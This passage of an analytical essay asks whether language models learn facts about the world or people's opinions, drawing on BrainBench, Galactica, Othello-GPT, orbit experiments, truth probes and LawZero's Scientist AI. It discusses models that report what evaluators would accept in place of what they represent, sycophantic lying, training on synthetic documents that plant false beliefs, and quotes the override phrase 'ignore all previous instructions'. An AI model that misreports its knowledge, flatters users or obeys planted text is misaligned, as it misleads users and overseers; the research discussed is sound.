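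The gain in truthfulness was small. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. The largest Galactica model chose the true answer to 26 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent for OPT and 19 per cent for another general model, BLOOM. The Galactica models with 6.7 billion parameters or fewer also scored 19 per cent. Taylor and colleagues concluded that bad data alone could not explain why language models do so poorly on this test. They also added worked examples of various tasks to the training data, and they acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of these examples from that of the scientific text. Some of Galactica's lead on other tests may therefore come from the worked examples.

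Galactica's corpus was also full of judgements that scientists hardly notice, because every paper's authors choose which other papers to cite. Galactica learned to predict these citations. Its predictions came closer to scientists' actual habits as the models grew, although even the largest model still favoured papers that were already popular. The model was predicting what people find worth mentioning, and it learned to do so from text that clearly meets the essay's standard.

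The protein data are a useful comparison because they contain no opinions. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, and Galactica processes each chain as a string of letters. Taylor and colleagues measured the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of the average training penalty and can be read as the number of equally likely options for the next letter. On proteins from elephants and their relatives, which the team had kept out of training, perplexity fell from 16.35 for the smallest model to 3.14 for the largest. But many of those proteins have close counterparts in other animals. For 51 proteins whose close counterparts the team had also removed, perplexity fell only from 20.62 to 17.26, which is not much better than guessing among 20 letters. So even from data without opinions, the model mostly learned to recognise resemblances and didn't learn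 enough about how proteins work to predict unfamiliar ones.

Meta released a public online demo of Galactica in November 2022 and took it down after three days, according to The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* gives false output as the reason, though Meta said only that it had "paused the demo". The theorem of Kalai and colleagues suggests that even a model trained on an accurate corpus will invent some facts. A scientific corpus may make these inventions harder to spot, because the model writes them in the style of a scientific paper.

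### Choosing the real result

The best evidence in the essay's favour comes from neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each abstract, neuroscientists wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". The task is to pick the real abstract.

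The researchers compute a model's perplexity for each version and count the version with the lower perplexity as its choice, without asking the model what the experiment found. The models averaged 81.4 per cent and the 171 human experts averaged 63.4 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the models were 31.4 points above chance and the experts 13.4. Restricting the human answers to the fifth with the highest self-rated expertise on each item raised the experts' average only to 66.2 per cent.

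A model could do well by having read the abstracts already. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- They compared each passage's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A passage that is hard to compress but has low perplexity has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts did not.
- They looked for better scores on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated as drafts before the models' training ended, and found none.
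- They trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded the test items, and it also beat the experts.

The compression check is weaker evidence than it sounds, because for models with known training data, it gave similar values for scientific articles in that data and articles outside it. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues take this as a sign that models store papers as general patterns, but it could also mean that the check can't detect a passage that appeared only once in the training data. The model trained from scratch is much better evidence, because its training data could not have contained the answers.

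The models also used the rest of the abstract. They did much worse when they were given only the sentences containing the altered result, so they weren't just choosing the more natural phrase. They also did worse when the researchers swapped in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield.

The models' scores seem unlikely to come from imitating neuroscientists' guesses, because the models would then find the same items hard as neuroscientists do, and they mostly don't. The correlation between which items a model found hard and which the experts did was 0.15 on average, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained models on neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order. These models did as well as models trained on normal text, and the items they found hard matched the experts' even less (a correlation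 of 0.05, against 0.13 for the models trained on normal text).

The results could still mean that the models are predicting what gets published rather than how brains work. Publication bias affects both the training papers and the test abstracts, and BrainBench counts the published result as the right answer. The background sentences of an abstract often reveal what the researchers hoped to find, and journals tend to favour papers that report finding it. A model that had learned this pattern would get some items right without knowing anything about brains. The experts saw the same sentences and know how journals work, so if this shortcut exists, they didn't use it well. I suspect the models are learning a good deal about brains and something about journals, but separating the two would take a test on experiments whose results nobody had selected for publication.

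Results on BrainBench also make the essay's proposed corpus of one to two billion tokens seem more plausible, despite its small size. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a model with 124 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience. It scored 63 per cent, about level with the experts, but only with a token vocabulary that was also fitted to neuroscience and kept technical terms whole. A version with 774 million parameters beat the experts after training on the same data. These results support the essay, although choosing between two abstracts in one field is a much narrower task than answering whatever a user might ask. They also don't show that a general corpus does harm. A small model trained first on web text and then on the neuroscience papers scored 63.5 per cent, and the large general models did far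 better than either small model.

Models do worse when they have to produce the result themselves. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, taken from papers published after March 2025. Some are multiple choice, and others require a number or a written explanation. The 15 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14 and 26 per cent, and human experts scored about 20 per cent. Both of those models now have successors, so the scores may already be out of date.

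The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they could answer. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80 per cent on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20 per cent regardless of their stated confidence. On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when the gap between the two perplexities was larger. The two studies used different questions and also measured confidence differently. Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence, while BrainBench derives it from the probabilities. A model may contain a usable signal about its own reliability that its answers do not reflect.

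Some outcomes are easier to predict. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had GPT-5 predict the scores that models would get on various tests, using only written descriptions of the experiments. Its average error was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for always guessing the average score. To rule out leaked answers, the researchers also made predictions for 79 results from 52 new papers before search engines had indexed the papers. A score is a phenomenon in this report's sense, but it can be included in the test only if somebody publishes it, so the question about BrainBench applies here too.

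### Books from before the web

Several groups have trained models only on text from before a certain year, usually to study history or to test forecasting on events that the training text can't cover. These models can also be used to test the essay's complaint about the internet. If the web turned models into predictors of opinion, a model trained only on text from before the web should be different.

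In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from books in Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (2026), by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, presents a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists talkie's sources as books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Ranke-4B, a family of models that the History LLMs project trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-off years from 1913 to 1946.

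Building such a model from scratch seems necessary. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cut-off does not reliably remove its information about later events. This fits the essay's view that later training can't fully undo what a model has learned.

Keeping later information out of the training data is difficult even then. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues tested models on events from Wikipedia's timelines and found that the historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cut-off. But TypewriterLM had also learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The team traced both leaks to journals founded before 1913 whose later volumes were catalogued under the starting date. Every model showed such leaks for under one per cent of later events. This is limited evidence that little leaked,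 because even the version of TypewriterLM with the best recall could correctly describe and date only 6.2 per cent of events before its cut-off.

These models may state the opinions of their period as facts. The History LLMs project gives the example of asking its 1913 model about the gravest dangers to peace. The model names Balkan tensions or Austro-German ambitions, because the newspapers of the time did. That answer is a judgement, and a good one, since war broke out the following year. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues describe their model as reflecting "one possible 1913 worldview", but their tests cover events, language and reasoning, not opinions. They add that modern social values might also have leaked into the model, which would be hard to detect because somebody would have to elicit the relevant answers and judge them.

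Without a proper measurement, the best evidence here is the books, and they suggest that the answer is yes. A medical manual from 1900 lists hysteria as a diagnosis in the same tone as a broken leg, and physics textbooks of the time describe the ether that was supposed to carry light. The writers were describing the world and expected others to check their work. The essay recommends this sort of text, but nothing in it would lead a model to treat the ether differently from the boiling point of water.

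According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, Talkie's developers turned it into an assistant using old reference works, including encyclopedias, letter-writing manuals and etiquette manuals. An etiquette manual meets every criterion the essay applies to craft manuals. It gives practical instructions, and a reader who follows bad ones will suffer the consequences. But those consequences come from other people's opinions. I don't see how a curator could decide whether an etiquette manual is referential text without first deciding whether social approval counts as part of the world.

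Leaving out the web also weakens a model's common sense, though less than standard tests suggest. On a test of everyday common sense, Talkie scored 49.8 per cent, about the same as the 48.8 per cent of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model trained on web pages that has less than an eighth as many parameters. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues then removed the questions that needed modern knowledge and had another model rewrite some of the rest in nineteenth-century prose. On the rewritten questions, GPT-2 XL scored 41.2 per cent and Talkie 52.3 per cent. Part of Talkie's apparent lack of common sense was therefore unfamiliarity with modern English.

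Talkie's answers don't reliably reflect 1930 either. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, it sometimes names Herbert Hoover as the current president of the United States, but it once answered that the president is Mr Buchanan and that people expect Mr Lincoln to succeed him. Someone who wrote that in the winter of 1860 was reporting a fact, but the sentence doesn't include its date, so a model that learns it without one can repeat it accurately and still be 70 years out of date.

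## Whether the model represents the event or the report

Cross-entropy determines which probabilities a perfectly trained model would give, but not how the model calculates them. A model could give "elevated" a probability of 66 per cent by estimating the patient's ammonia level and allowing for which cases doctors write up. It could also arrive at 66 per cent by learning only how often the word appears in such reports, and its loss would be the same.

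### Why predicting text might require a model of the world

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says in Patel's March 2023 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that a model which predicts the next token well must understand "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argues that something in the world produces the patterns in text, and that a model needs to know what it is to compress them.

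Sutskever goes on to list people's thoughts, feelings and ideas as the causes, so the reality he means includes writers' minds as well as the things they write about. He is answering the suggestion that next-token prediction can at best match human performance. He argues that a good enough model could extrapolate from ordinary people to what a person of great insight would do, even if no such person exists. That is still a prediction about a person, although someone with enough insight would also be right about the patient's ammonia.

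Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives examples of text that is harder to predict than to write. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a model has to factorise 8,633 to predict the primes that follow it. The results section of a scientific paper is harder to predict than to write for the same reason as the hospital report. Even a tired doctor's mistake is harder to predict than to make, because the predictor has to work out which mistake that particular doctor will make.

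These examples show that training still rewards better predictions once a model is as capable as the people who wrote its corpus, but not that any model will make those predictions. Yudkowsky accepts that a model won't factorise very large numbers, and the best it can do then is spread its probability over plausible digits.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, give a more specific reason to expect a model of the world. They find it implausible that a capable language model simulates only the author of a text, because what people write depends on their surroundings. For example, a simulated doctor copying out laboratory results needs a simulated laboratory sheet to copy from. They expect a model to represent the author's immediate surroundings in some detail and more distant things roughly, because each extra detail about the world improves the predictions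 by less than the last.

Hubinger and colleagues compare the corpus to the output of a camera. The "camera" is everything between the world and the training data, including what people put online, what a program collects and what the developers filter out. Predicting the data well requires a model of both the camera and the world, just as predicting hospital reports well requires information about which cases doctors write up.

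A model given the prompt "The patient's ammonia was normal" has to infer what circumstances would produce a document containing that sentence, and the sentence may be false in those circumstances. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. In their example, a model is given a report that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, it may infer that he is going home to his family, but if it has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it may infer that there has been an earthquake. Adding web addresses to the training data would help, but an address is another observation, which somebody could have faked.

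This is a hypothesis about what large models do. Hubinger and colleagues list several alternatives, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, and claim only that their hypothesis plausibly describes the models of the time.

### Predicting people in order to predict events

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that text prediction is not limited to human ability, but he asked whether a model works out what will happen in order to predict what a person will say, or predicts what a person would say and infers from that what will happen. We cannot tell from the loss which of these a model does.

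Christiano suggested testing this by asking the model directly how a news story will turn out, then having it predict the words of a person who is thinking the story through step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, much of the model's ability comes from copying reasoning steps that work for people. He expected each method to be better in some ways, because models also learn a good deal about news stories that people don't know. A model with unlimited ability would gain almost nothing by copying human reasoning, but he expected AI to transform the world long before models reached that point.

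Some evidence now supports each route. The models tested on BrainBench wrote out no reasoning, and the items that were hard for them mostly differed from those that were hard for the neuroscientists, which suggests that the models predicted results directly. But current models answer many questions better after writing out a long chain of reasoning, which is closer to what Christiano's imagined person does. Reinforcement learning, however, rewards right answers rather than human-like steps, so a model's written reasoning may become less human with further training.

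*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models learn the human picture of the world rather than the world itself. It cites an estimate that human senses take in about a billion bits of information per second, while human behaviour expresses about ten. People therefore reason with a heavily compressed picture, and their writing records that picture. Anything that neither human senses nor scientific instruments can detect is missing from it. Liu, Gong and colleagues think this explains why models do so well on tasks that people understand.

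They offer this as a discussion of their main result, a theorem about what next-token training puts inside a model. The theorem assumes that hidden concepts, c, give rise to the text. Under certain conditions, a model's internal representation of a text x is then approximately

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b

Here, [log p(c | x)] lists the log probability of every combination of concepts given the text, A is a fixed matrix, and b is a fixed vector. So the model stores the concepts' probabilities in a form from which simple arithmetic can partly recover them.

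The theorem applies whether the concept is "her ammonia is raised" or "the doctor believes that her ammonia is raised", so it doesn't support the claim about the human picture over its rival. The experiments don't either. They test 27 concepts such as male and female, singular and plural, or English and French, none of which concerns whether a statement is true.

The argument from compression also leaves out records that contain more than their writers understood, such as astronomers' tables that contained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had inferred Neptune from them. Astronomers later used these irregularities to work out the planet's position, and Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives Neptune as an example of something that people inferred before they could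 observe it. A model trained on the earlier tables could have reduced its loss by representing Neptune, even though no writer knew of the planet. It could also have done so by learning the irregularities as a pattern, without representing a planet.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter model only on the positions of planets and their suns, so their experiment is a good test of what a model can learn from a corpus without opinions. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and turned the positions into 20 billion tokens. The model learned to predict the next position in solar systems it had not seen. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the positions and were much more accurate than a forecast that each planet would stay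 where it was.

The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the model had been calculating orbits from this law, a little further training should have been enough for it to predict the forces too. The researchers trained it on the correct forces at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, but its predictions for the other points were poor.

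They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a much simpler method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

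Human judgement can't explain this failure, because the data contained none. Physics textbooks state the law in a single line, so a model trained on what physicists write can at least repeat it, but it may not be able to use it. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. They gave each model the positions from five solar systems, with the force filled in at 10 of 450 points, and asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the models also had to recognise the problem.

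In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the original failure to the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model began with no information about which bins were adjacent. Even after training, its internal map of the bins was too rough for calculating distances accurately, and the force depends on distance.

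Liu, Sanborn and colleagues therefore trained new models on the coordinates themselves, using simpler orbits with one planet. They also varied how many past positions a model could see. In Newton's physics, two are enough:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration comes from the force of gravity at the current position. A model can also predict an orbit as Johannes Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to many past positions and continuing along the curve. The researchers measured how accurately they could read the force and the shape of the ellipse from each model's internal numbers. They scored this with R², the share of the variation the fit explains.

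| Past positions the model could see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The models that saw more positions predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. But they represented the force less precisely. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues obtained Newton's description only by withholding information that would have helped the model predict.

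Both experiments show that a model can predict phenomena very well without learning the mechanism behind them. Neither shows a model representing opinions in place of events, since an ellipse is as much a fact about the world as a force is. But failing to learn the mechanism matters when circumstances change. For example, a model that has learned the usual course of liver failure from case reports may predict the next ammonia reading well, but be of little help with a patient given a drug that no report mentions.

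### What a model of Othello keeps

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces on 64 squares. In 2023, researchers studied models trained on lists of Othello moves, one of which became known as Othello-GPT. The lists never show the board, so the researchers asked whether the models would compute its state anyway.

Researchers use probes to test what a model represents. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from the hidden state, such as whether a square on an Othello board is black, white or empty. Researchers have used probes to recover the board from Othello-GPT's hidden states, although Vafa and colleagues note that the results differed between probes for the ordinary board and probes for a board whose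 colours swap according to whose turn it is. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

Vafa and colleagues instead studied how models trained on 20 million games learned new tasks. When trained to reconstruct the board, the models often produced one with pieces in the wrong places but exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The models seemed to represent just enough of the board to predict the next move, and they tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike.

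That is still a lot of information. After learning to predict moves, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) could be trained to tell with 95.6 per cent accuracy which colour had more pieces. The same network without the earlier training reached 75.4 per cent.

Training on the hospital reports would similarly favor keeping some facts and losing others. If a careful doctor writes "elevated" for one patient and "normal" for another, a model that represents the difference between the patients' ammonia levels will predict the reports better. Representing that difference won't help if a careless doctor pastes the same paragraph into both files. But the Othello experiments can't show what a model does when a record is wrong, because their transcripts contain only the actual moves.

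### Two ways to answer a question about the vault

A model might represent both the patient's ammonia level and what the doctor will write about it. Someone who wanted the actual level would then have to get the model to report the right one. Christiano and colleagues described the general problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means that people can't observe it directly.

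Their best-known example, which Hubinger and colleagues also use, is a model that predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The model can therefore predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond, whether or not the diamond is still there. Answering a question about the diamond itself requires a way to translate the model's internal state into an answer.

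*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) says that this reader might turn out to be either a direct translator, which reports what the model represents as true, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the evidence they can see. If the thief has used the screen and the model has detected it, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there.

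Suppose people label 1,000 recordings from the vault and get every one right. The direct translator and the human simulator both match all 1,000 labels, so they have the same loss, and more correct labels would not change that. Now suppose people get 10 of the labels wrong because the screen misled them. The human simulator still matches all 1,000 labels, but the direct translator matches only 990, so the mistakes favour the human simulator.

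Training might still favour the direct translator if it were simpler to learn. A model that predicts camera images already represents the vault, but would also need a model of people to predict what they would conclude. The direct translator's advantage is much smaller in a language model, because next-token training has already taught the model a great deal about what people conclude and say.

Friedl and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. One of their examples is a model that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can check an answer about the temperature, but they have no record of whether the sun was shining, so their feedback can't depend directly on the sunshine. After training, the model might answer questions about sunshine with its own best estimate or with whatever the people evaluating it would accept as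 true.

According to the theorem, no training method based only on feedback about a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. Making the model more capable doesn't help, because Friedl and colleagues already assume a model that adapts perfectly to new circumstances, for example by disregarding a wind gauge that has jammed. Such a model can represent that the gauge has jammed and still output what people would believe from reading it.

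The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that honest models are unlikely. It also doesn't cover methods that look at a model's internal state. It does apply to systems without goals of their own, including the one that Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero propose. Their proposal partly addresses the problem by marking claims and facts differently in the training data.

Another suggestion, from *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, is to tell the model during training how good its evaluator is, using evaluators of varying quality, and then ask for the verdict of an ideal one. The ideal evaluator resembles Sutskever's person of great insight. The verdict of an evaluator who could see everything would match the facts, so the human simulator and the direct translator would agree. But the training data contains no verdicts from such an evaluator, and the model might extrapolate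 to one who makes the usual mistakes with more confidence.

### Looking for truth inside the model

Researchers have also looked for truth directly in hidden states. A simple method is to subtract the average hidden state for a set of false statements from the average for a set of true ones. The difference is a direction, d, and the score for a new statement with hidden state h is the dot product d · h, the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) uses a method of this kind with only fifty labelled examples. It also describes earlier work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found such directions in several families of models and showed that directions found with statements on one factual subject also worked on another.

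The labels cause the same difficulty as in the vault example. Researchers choose statements whose truth they know, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and nearly everyone believes these statements too, so a direction for "true" and a direction for "most people would agree" would classify them equally well.

Researchers can partly separate the event from the report by writing examples in which somebody is wrong. A prompt might include a laboratory sheet showing a raised ammonia level and a consultant who thinks the level is normal. If a probe gives a high score to "her ammonia is raised", it isn't tracking the consultant's opinion. It could still be tracking the researchers' opinion, because they decided which statements to label as true, and their labels can't reveal a mistake they all share.

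One way to avoid using labels is to look for a direction that treats a statement and its negation consistently. If a probe gives "her ammonia is raised" a probability of 0.8, it should give "her ammonia is not raised" a probability of 0.2. *Correctness Is a Direction* reports that this method can find a direction for truth even when the model's answer is wrong. But a consultant who is 80 per cent sure that the ammonia is raised should also be 20 per cent sure that it isn't, and statements about the events of a novel follow the same rule. A probe chosen only for consistency could therefore pick up a character's beliefs instead of the truth.

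Negation also causes problems for probes trained with labels. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on the negated versions. From the fourth layer onwards, the probes were almost perfect on the original statements. But in layers four to ten, they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, they worked on both the original and negated statements.

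A likely explanation is that the early layers represent whether the words go together. "Paris", "capital" and "France" also go together in "Paris is not the capital of France", so a probe that relies on this would classify that sentence as true. It would then be measuring which words people tend to use together, even though it scored very well on the statements it was trained on. The recovery in later layers is good evidence that models also compute something closer to the meaning of the whole sentence.

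*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and on several kinds of dishonesty. Probes trained in one area worked well in most of the others. A suitable measure of the angle between two probes' directions predicted almost exactly how well one would do in the other's area (R² = 0.98).

This result is harder to interpret because the study included fiction and ethics. If the same direction marks both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Frodo returned to the Shire" as true, it can't represent only facts about the world. It may be closer to representing what an informed person would say in the context. No experiment can settle an ethical statement, so its label has to come from someone's judgement. The study also found narrower directions that applied to only one kind of truth, so a probe for empirical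 facts alone may be possible.

The probes failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and on a kind of dishonesty that the study calls "expectation-inverted". The failure on sycophancy matters most here because the facts and the user's opinion differ in such cases. A probe validated only on capitals and definitions could not reliably show whether an assistant was merely agreeing with a doctor's mistaken diagnosis. Post-training seems to make detecting sycophancy harder, since it moved the direction for sycophantic lying further from the others. A probe fitted to a base model may therefore need retesting on the assistant developed from it.

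## Labelling claims as claims

Researchers use probes to look for the difference between facts and claims inside a trained model. Developers could instead mark each sentence in the training data as somebody's claim or as an established fact. Curators could then leave opinions in the corpus rather than having to decide which ones to remove.

### Labels in ordinary training

The simplest version puts a label in front of each document and leaves next-token training unchanged. In the hospital example, the best prediction for "elevated" was 79.8 per cent when the careful and the careless doctor were equally likely to have written the report. If every report began with its author's name, the model could learn each doctor's rate separately. A user could then put the careful doctor's name at the top of a prompt and get 69.6 per cent, very close to the true rate of 70.

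A label only determines whose writing the model predicts. If the label names a doctor, the model predicts what that doctor would write, and the user still has to find out from another source which doctors are careful.

A blunter label marks a whole document as false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on synthetic documents that present a false claim as fact, then measuring how far the models treat the claim as true. In one version, every document opened with a disclaimer saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimer and classed the content as false. But training on the documents could still make the models treat the content as true, and the disclaimers weakened this effect only for egregious falsehoods.

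*Believe It or Not* leaves open whether the models ignored the disclaimers during training or took them into account and absorbed the content anyway. Both seem possible given the training loss. The document asserts the false claim after the disclaimer, and the model reduces its loss by predicting those words. It could do so by making the claim more probable either only after a disclaimer or everywhere. Training penalises the second solution only if other documents in the same run contradict the claim.

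### Two kinds of record

LawZero's proposed system, Scientist AI, changes the training objective as well as the labels. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05.

The process starts by sorting raw text. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, called this step "truthification", and Bengio and colleagues now call it epistemic contextualization. It produces two kinds of record:

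- A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of a program that somebody has run, or a proven statement.
- A communication act records that a particular source said something, along with where and when. It leaves open whether the source was right.

Text is treated as a communication act by default, including tweets and, for Bengio, even claims in scientific papers. Each claim is converted into a record that someone made it, which is true even if the claim is false. For example, the Flat Earth Society is wrong that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, but its list of frequently asked questions did make this claim in 2025. Text that is neither true nor false can be converted in the same way, so "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said hello.

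In the invented case report about the woman with cirrhosis, the ammonia reading, the diagnosis and the recommendation to start lactulose early would all be labelled as the author's claims. Two people classifying them wouldn't need to agree on where observation ends and opinion begins. The reading of 95 µmol/L would presumably count as a factual observation only if it came directly from the laboratory's system.

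The published examples don't quite follow this rule. Bengio and colleagues put "The Earth orbits the Sun" in factual syntax, and LawZero does the same with "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Scientists inferred both claims from many measurements, so neither is itself a measured value, a program's output or a proof. Elsewhere, the paper treats scientific theories as communication acts so that the Predictor doesn't have to treat the current consensus as true.

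The inconsistency matters because training treats factual records as given. If developers can add conclusions they consider certain, their judgements enter the only part of the dataset that later evidence can't correct. A strict rule avoids this but leaves far fewer factual records. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting may introduce occasional errors, and suggest checks on data quality and more cautious answers where safety is at stake.

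The labels might also make the system harder to manipulate. Someone who plants the words "ignore all previous instructions" on a web page adds only a record that somebody wrote those words. But this protection depends on the sorting, and Bengio and colleagues don't claim it would survive an attack on that process.

### From "A wrote X" to "X is true"

A model that learned only from communication acts could end up predicting who says what. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require the system to consider the truth of a claim as a possible reason someone made it. "Her ammonia was raised" becomes a latent variable behind "The doctor wrote that her ammonia was raised". A component called the Explainer proposes further latent statements, such as "The doctor copied an old paragraph", and the Predictor assigns a probability to each.

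The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement after taking all the records into account:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, and Dₙ is the dataset of n records. P₀ is the prior, which gives the probabilities before any data is seen and favours simpler explanations. The training objective must be zero when the Predictor's answer to every query equals the posterior, and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy, by contrast, is lowest when a model reproduces the frequencies of the next token.

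Scientist AI's trained Predictor would predict both phenomena and judgements, depending on the syntax of the query. A user can ask in factual syntax how likely it is that the patient's ammonia was raised, or in the syntax of communication acts how likely a doctor is to write that it was. Bengio expects the answer to the second question to match an ordinary language model's. Bengio and colleagues also describe how to recover next-token prediction from the system. For each possible next token, one asks for the probability that the text continues in any of the ways that start with that token.

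The formal model also includes variables that represent which statements end up in the dataset. This could help with the ammonia reports, which over-represented cases with raised ammonia. But labelling the reports doesn't reveal how often doctors write up each kind of case, so the Predictor would still need something like an audit of all admissions.

### Three notes about one patient

Suppose a ward note, a referral letter and a discharge summary all state that a patient's ammonia was raised on the third day. Call this claim X and give it a prior probability of 0.5. Each author, working independently, asserts X with a probability of 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The posterior is then

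P(X | three assertions) = (0.5 × 0.8³) / (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 0.512 / 0.539 ≈ 0.95

The probability that a fourth independent author also asserts X is

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 ≈ 0.775

Further assertions would bring the probability of X arbitrarily close to 1, but the probability that the next author asserts X could not exceed 0.8, because authors omit a raised level a fifth of the time. Anyone who treated the frequency of the statement as the probability of the fact would underestimate the probability of X for this patient.

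If the letter and the summary merely copied the ward note, there is only one independent assertion, and the probability of X falls to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73. Usually nobody records the copying, so the system has to treat it as another latent variable. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent chance that both documents copied the note. Three matching assertions are more likely if there was copying, so that chance rises to about 67 per cent. The probability of X is then an average over the two possibilities:

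0.67 × 0.73 + 0.33 × 0.95 ≈ 0.80

The proposed system can answer questions in this way, with the Explainer suggesting the possibilities and the Predictor supplying the numbers.

If the two reliabilities are swapped, authors assert X with a probability of 0.3 when it is true and 0.8 when it is false. This could happen if a form's tick boxes were the wrong way round. The table compares the results.

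| Assumption about the three documents | Probability that X is true | Probability that a fourth independent author asserts X |
|---|---|---|
| Independent authors | 95% | 77.5% |
| Two copied the other | 73% | 66% |
| Independent authors, reliabilities swapped | 5% | 77.5% |

Swapping the reliabilities turns a claim that is almost certainly true into one that is almost certainly false, but doesn't change what the fourth author is likely to write. The prediction stays the same for every pattern of assertions and omissions, because true and false cases are equally common here and the swap only exchanges them. Reading a million more documents about separate claims of this kind would not show which assumption was right. An unequal prior wouldn't help if the system had to learn it from the same documents, because reversing the prior along with the reliabilities would fit them equally well.

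A few measurements can show which set of reliabilities is correct. Suppose laboratory records show that ten other patients had raised ammonia, and authors asserted this for eight of them. That result is about 209 times as likely under the original reliabilities as under the swapped ones. But such measurements only help with claims about which the authors make similar mistakes. A hospital's ammonia records, for example, reveal little about how reliable its doctors are about their patients' pain.

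Logical relations between claims can also help, as Bengio and colleagues expect. If two unrelated claims, A and B, each have a prior of 0.5, the combined claim "A and B" is true 25 per cent of the time. If authors treat it like any other claim, they assert it in 42.5 per cent of cases with the original reliabilities and 67.5 per cent with the swapped ones. A system that kept the meaning of "and" fixed could therefore detect the swap without any measurements. It would have more trouble with a logically consistent mistake that everyone shares, such as the ether in the physics books of 1900.

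### Topics with no measurements

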